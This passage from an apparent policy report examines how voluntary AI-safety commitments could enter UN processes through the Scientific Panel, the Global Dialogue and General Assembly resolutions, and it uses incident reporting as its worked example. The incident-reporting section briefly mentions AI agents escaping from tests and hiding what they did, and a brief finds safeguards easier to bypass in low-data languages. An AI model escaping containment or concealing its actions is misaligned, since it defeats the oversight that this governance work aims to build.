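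Supporters of Resolution 1540 replied that the danger was urgent. Algeria, another Council member in 2004, accepted that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate, but thought that a serious threat and the lack of binding standards justified an exception. The Council can act quickly. It adopted Resolution 1373 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, whereas no signatory had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention 18 months after it opened for signature. With AI, delay could do permanent damage, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

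Urgency is a good reason for the narrow version. Nearly every state has already renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, so the Council would close a gap in rules that governments had accepted. Urgency is a much weaker reason for the broad version, which would settle questions that states have not agreed on, such as how much risk is tolerable and who may build a model. Adopting a resolution quickly also does not guarantee that states will carry it out quickly. Most governments were late with a report on laws against nuclear terrorism, and few of them have anyone who could draft a law on frontier models.

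Sponsors could meet part of the objection by holding an open debate on the draft, as the Council did in 2004, and by asking the General Assembly for its views before the vote. They could also make the duties expire after, say, five years. That would suit a technology that changes quickly, but it would let a single permanent member end the duties by vetoing their renewal, whereas a veto would otherwise protect them from repeal. Developers that disliked the duties would also know when to start lobbying against renewal.

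## The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue as ways in

A Security Council resolution would bind every state, but any permanent member could veto it. No government has a veto over what the UN's two new AI bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, publish, largely because neither body can bind anyone. The sponsor of a commitment made by a small group can use them to bring it into UN discussions without first asking 193 governments to approve it.

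### How the two bodies work

The General Assembly promised both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that it adopted in September 2024. The detailed rules are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted on 26 August 2025. No member, including the United States, asked for a vote. Both bodies may deal only with non-military AI.

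The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Secretary-General draws up a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. It appointed the first 40 in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and will serve until February 2029. Every permanent member of the Security Council has at least one national on the Panel, and the United States has two.

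The Panel must publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may also publish thematic briefs on subjects it chooses, and its co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year. It reviews existing research and does not run its own tests. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. By contrast, governments approve the main summary of each UN climate report line by line. A government can't delete a finding it dislikes from the AI Panel's report, but it hasn't accepted the findings either, and its diplomats can say so when someone quotes the report in a negotiation.

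The Panel can also work quickly. A full assessment by the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The AI Panel published its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face, about two months after the attack. Because the briefs are produced so quickly, they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

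The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. All member states can attend, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so they cannot block any part of it and are not committed to anything in it.

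The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly did not define "common understandings", and they may turn out to be very general. But they are the only text in the process that governments are due to negotiate, so a sponsor who wants more than a mention in a summary should try to get its commitments included in them.

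### The first session in Geneva

The first full session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres later said 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He presumably meant that they had been absent from the smaller forums where governments wrote most of the existing texts. The claim cannot be literally true, since every UN member could take part in the Assembly's resolutions on AI.

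The organisers wanted to connect those forums. Before the session, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador presented the Dialogue as a universal forum, and Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* describes its aim as linking existing initiatives. The programme, published in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, included a "Dialogue of Dialogues" for this purpose. The sponsors of the G7's code and China's initiative could explain them in such a body, which would not have to choose between the two. Governments that had no part in writing either could ask why they differ.

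In the written submissions that Tanner and colleagues describe, governments had put capacity-building ahead of safety, and the co-chairs' summary reflects that. The abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging convergence:

1. AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
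2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can benefit, so closing them requires sustained investment.
3. Governments and others must consider human rights throughout the life cycle of AI, especially the protection of children.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring existing initiatives closer together.

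The abstract names no club text, and none of the four areas is specifically about frontier AI. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups wanted the summary to go much further and include prohibitions, among them one on AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse. The four areas don't include such a ban, though Anthropic's chief executive later suggested something close to it to the Security Council as a starting point.

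### Letting the Panel judge whether a text works

The Panel could bring a club text into the UN by assessing it. In its preliminary report, presented in Geneva, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use, including voluntary commitments by developers. These instruments were fragmented and mostly at company level, and their effects were rarely measured. The Panel described the AI summits, the International Network of testing institutes and the Frontier Model Forum as useful but "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It plans a thematic brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate them. By early December it had published briefs on the Hugging Face attack and capacity-building, but apparently not this one.

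This approach could get around the objection to authorship. If the Panel found that developers who followed one of the Hiroshima Code's actions had fewer serious accidents, a government could adopt the same practice and cite a UN body instead of the G7. Evidence from the Bletchley process has already reached the UN in a similar way, without anyone having to ask the Assembly to endorse that process. The Panel's report cites the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit and which Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, leads.

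But the Panel can only review research that exists, and Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House promises cover disclosure rather than behaviour. The Panel's report lists the effectiveness of governance instruments among the subjects it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about. A careful brief might therefore say mostly that nobody knows whether the texts work. Sponsors could use that finding to ask companies for the missing data, but opponents could equally use it to argue that the texts have not been shown to work.

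Even with good evidence, the Panel will not tell governments what to do, because its co-chairs want to keep politics out of the evidence. It came close to recommending a UN platform for developers, governments and scientists when it called one "one promising option". Still, a sponsor can at best hope for a finding that outside testers catch dangerous flaws, and will have to argue separately that states should require outside testing.

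Some researchers also doubt that the Panel has shown it is independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of the funding. The report also doesn't include declarations of Panel members' interests. Candidates must disclose their interests when they apply, but the Assembly did not require the UN to publish these disclosures. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Their critique is hardly hostile, since Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

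Japan has led the Hiroshima process and now helps to pay for the Panel. If the Panel assessed the Hiroshima Code favourably, Russia or China could easily call the assessment biased, even if Japan had no influence on it. Publishing the terms of donations to the Panel would make that charge harder to sustain.

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the Panel relies heavily on evidence from developers, even though it warns about developers who assess themselves. They wanted it to build more on rules already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on generative AI. The planned brief would be a good place to do this, because governments would learn more from a comparison of voluntary promises with laws on the same subject than from an assessment of the promises alone.

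### Letting the Dialogue record a practice

The Dialogue could take up a club text by recording it as existing government or company practice. The General Assembly asked the Dialogue to share best practices and to discuss how different approaches to governing AI can work together. According to a United Nations transcript, the thematic sessions in Geneva were meant to produce ideas and possible priority actions for the co-chairs' summary. Japan could present the OECD's questionnaire in such a session, and Singapore could explain what went wrong in the testing institutes' joint exercises. The co-chairs could then write in their summary that several delegations had found these practices useful.

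A sentence like that has less standing than "takes note of" in a resolution, because the Assembly has not adopted it. It can still help, because other governments hear about the practice and a diplomat drafting a resolution can show that it has come up at the UN without an outcry. The United States is also less likely to oppose a summary that it never had to approve than a resolution, and it did send an official to Geneva.

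The weakness of a co-chairs' summary is that it can include almost anything. If it lists the Hiroshima Code beside a dozen other initiatives, readers will not learn which require the most of developers or which companies comply. A government could present a weak policy as good practice, and other delegations would usually be too polite to object. The Dialogue would be more useful if presenters had to explain what a practice changed and give their evidence, which is also the information the Panel lacks.

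### Following incident reporting through the UN

A common system for reporting AI incidents is a good test of this route because it has so much support. Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked the Security Council for some form of it, and the United States and China have agreed to a channel of their own. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm". This includes near misses, such as an agent that escapes from a test but is stopped by another safeguard. Other developers would want to know about such a case because the next agent might not be stopped.

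Developers that follow the Hiroshima Code agree to share information on incidents, but the code doesn't specify what form to use, when to report or whom to report to. The OECD has developed a common framework for incident reporting, which it says would help countries compare data and align their rules. European, Californian and New York laws already set different reporting deadlines. Other governments might not adopt the framework if they see it as a form that rich countries designed for themselves.

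**The Panel brief.** When the Panel published its September brief, its member Qinghua Lu said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems through methods that include incident reporting (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The brief on governance instruments could build on this by comparing how many incidents existing reporting schemes catch and whether anyone fixes the causes. But the Panel might choose other examples, or find too little research to compare the schemes. Lu also warned that methods from other industries may not be enough for AI agents that are hard to monitor. A pilot usually knows about a near miss, but a company may not notice an incident, and so cannot report it, if its agent hides what it did.

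**The Dialogue summary.** Suppose that several governments raise the subject at the next session. The co-chairs might write this invented sentence:

> Many delegations saw value in common terms for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, building on existing frameworks.

The sentence might never appear, since the co-chairs choose the topics and most governments care more about capacity-building. Getting the same idea into the common understandings would be harder. The Assembly did not specify whether every government must agree to them, but if the co-chairs insist on consensus, a single government could have the sentence removed. The United States would be the most likely to object, because of the forum.

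**The Assembly resolution.** A sponsor could then propose a clause such as this one, also invented:

> *Encourages* Member States to use common terms for serious AI incidents and near misses, and to require developers under their jurisdiction to report them to a national authority; and *requests* the Secretary-General to publish each year a summary of the information that Member States choose to share;

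Russia and China would have little reason to object, because reports would go to national authorities. The clause could pass without American support, as the 2025 text on military AI did, but it would then depend on information volunteered by the United States, whose companies have had the best-known incidents so far.

The earliest realistic date for all this is December 2027, 17 months after the attack on Hugging Face. Any member state could skip the first three stages and put the clause directly to the Assembly. The longer route is worth taking only if the evidence and the discussion win over governments that would otherwise distrust a text from the OECD.

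An annual summary could show that AI agents in several countries had escaped in the same way, but it would be too slow for emergencies. Urgent alerts are better sent directly between governments and companies. The UN could concentrate on the slower work of agreeing on terms and publishing lessons.

### The calls of November 2026

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. At the end, Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which allAfrica quotes him describing as "a common foundation for AI safety". It would include:

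- shared safety measures, safeguards and standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put all this into practice

Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

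Most of this already appears in documents written by small groups of states. The Hiroshima Code includes outside testing and public reporting, and the International Network has guidance on evaluation. The framework would in effect rewrite parts of these documents for 193 states and add help for countries that cannot carry them out alone. The United States would probably find independent oversight the hardest part to accept.

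A year is also very little time, given that Camelli and de Mooij allowed 24 months for their similar roadmap. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. A Secretary-General can call for negotiations but cannot make governments hold them, so a member state would have to sponsor the framework. None appears to have offered by early December.

The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. It also calls for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, regional pools of computing power and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that safety and inclusion cannot be separated, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot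 protect its people.

A Panel brief published just before the summit supports that argument. It found that safeguards are easier to bypass in some languages with little digital data, according to the summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. This finding agrees with the results of the testing institutes' joint exercises and strengthens the case for paying testers who speak those languages.

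Two leaders suggested ways to put pressure on developers without a UN vote. Mottley wanted governments to be able to cut off a model in an emergency and said this should be a condition of buying it. President Macron said by video that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. He also said 18 heads of state and government had now signed the Paris Call, twice the number of countries on the Dutch government's list two weeks earlier. A developer could probably ignore such a condition if only Barbados set it, but would find that harder if 18 governments did.

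On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The compact would be another text agreed by a small group, but the G20 includes all five permanent members of the Security Council, India, Brazil and the African Union. If the G20 agreed to it, the American and Russian governments would have accepted its content before anyone took it to the General Assembly. Because the G20 works by consensus, though, either government could insist on weakening the compact first.

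### The dates that matter in 2027

| Date | Event | What could happen to a club text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A new Secretary-General takes office | The new leader could take up Guterres's framework or drop it |
| 3 and 4 May | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Delegations could present it as good practice, and the co-chairs could include it in their summary |
| 21 and 22 June | AI summit in Geneva | Governments could revise it or write another |
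| September | The Assembly's 82nd session opens | The review of the Global Digital Compact could take up the common understandings |
| October and November | The Assembly's committees consider drafts | A sponsor could propose a resolution |
| 23 November | One year since Guterres's call | His deadline for the framework passes |

Britain will also pursue the Manchester Compact during the year.

The Panel's next annual report will inform the May session, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs will be Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. South Korea co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments and helped bring military AI to the General Assembly, so its diplomats know the text of the commitments and how to bring an AI issue to the Assembly. Co-chairs are supposed to be neutral, but they choose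 the topics, and they are more likely to include frontier safety if governments ask for it early in the year.

The May session is the only remaining session of the Dialogue with a date. The Assembly decided in 2025 that the Dialogue should meet every year, but it arranged only the first two sessions and left open whether the Panel and the Dialogue would continue under their present terms. It may decide this during its 82nd session. The United States could try to close both bodies then, but it would struggle to win a majority, since only Paraguay joined it in voting against appointing the Panel's members. A lack of money is the more realistic danger. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources, and they rely on voluntary contributions for much of the rest, including travel for delegates from the countries that the smaller groups left out.
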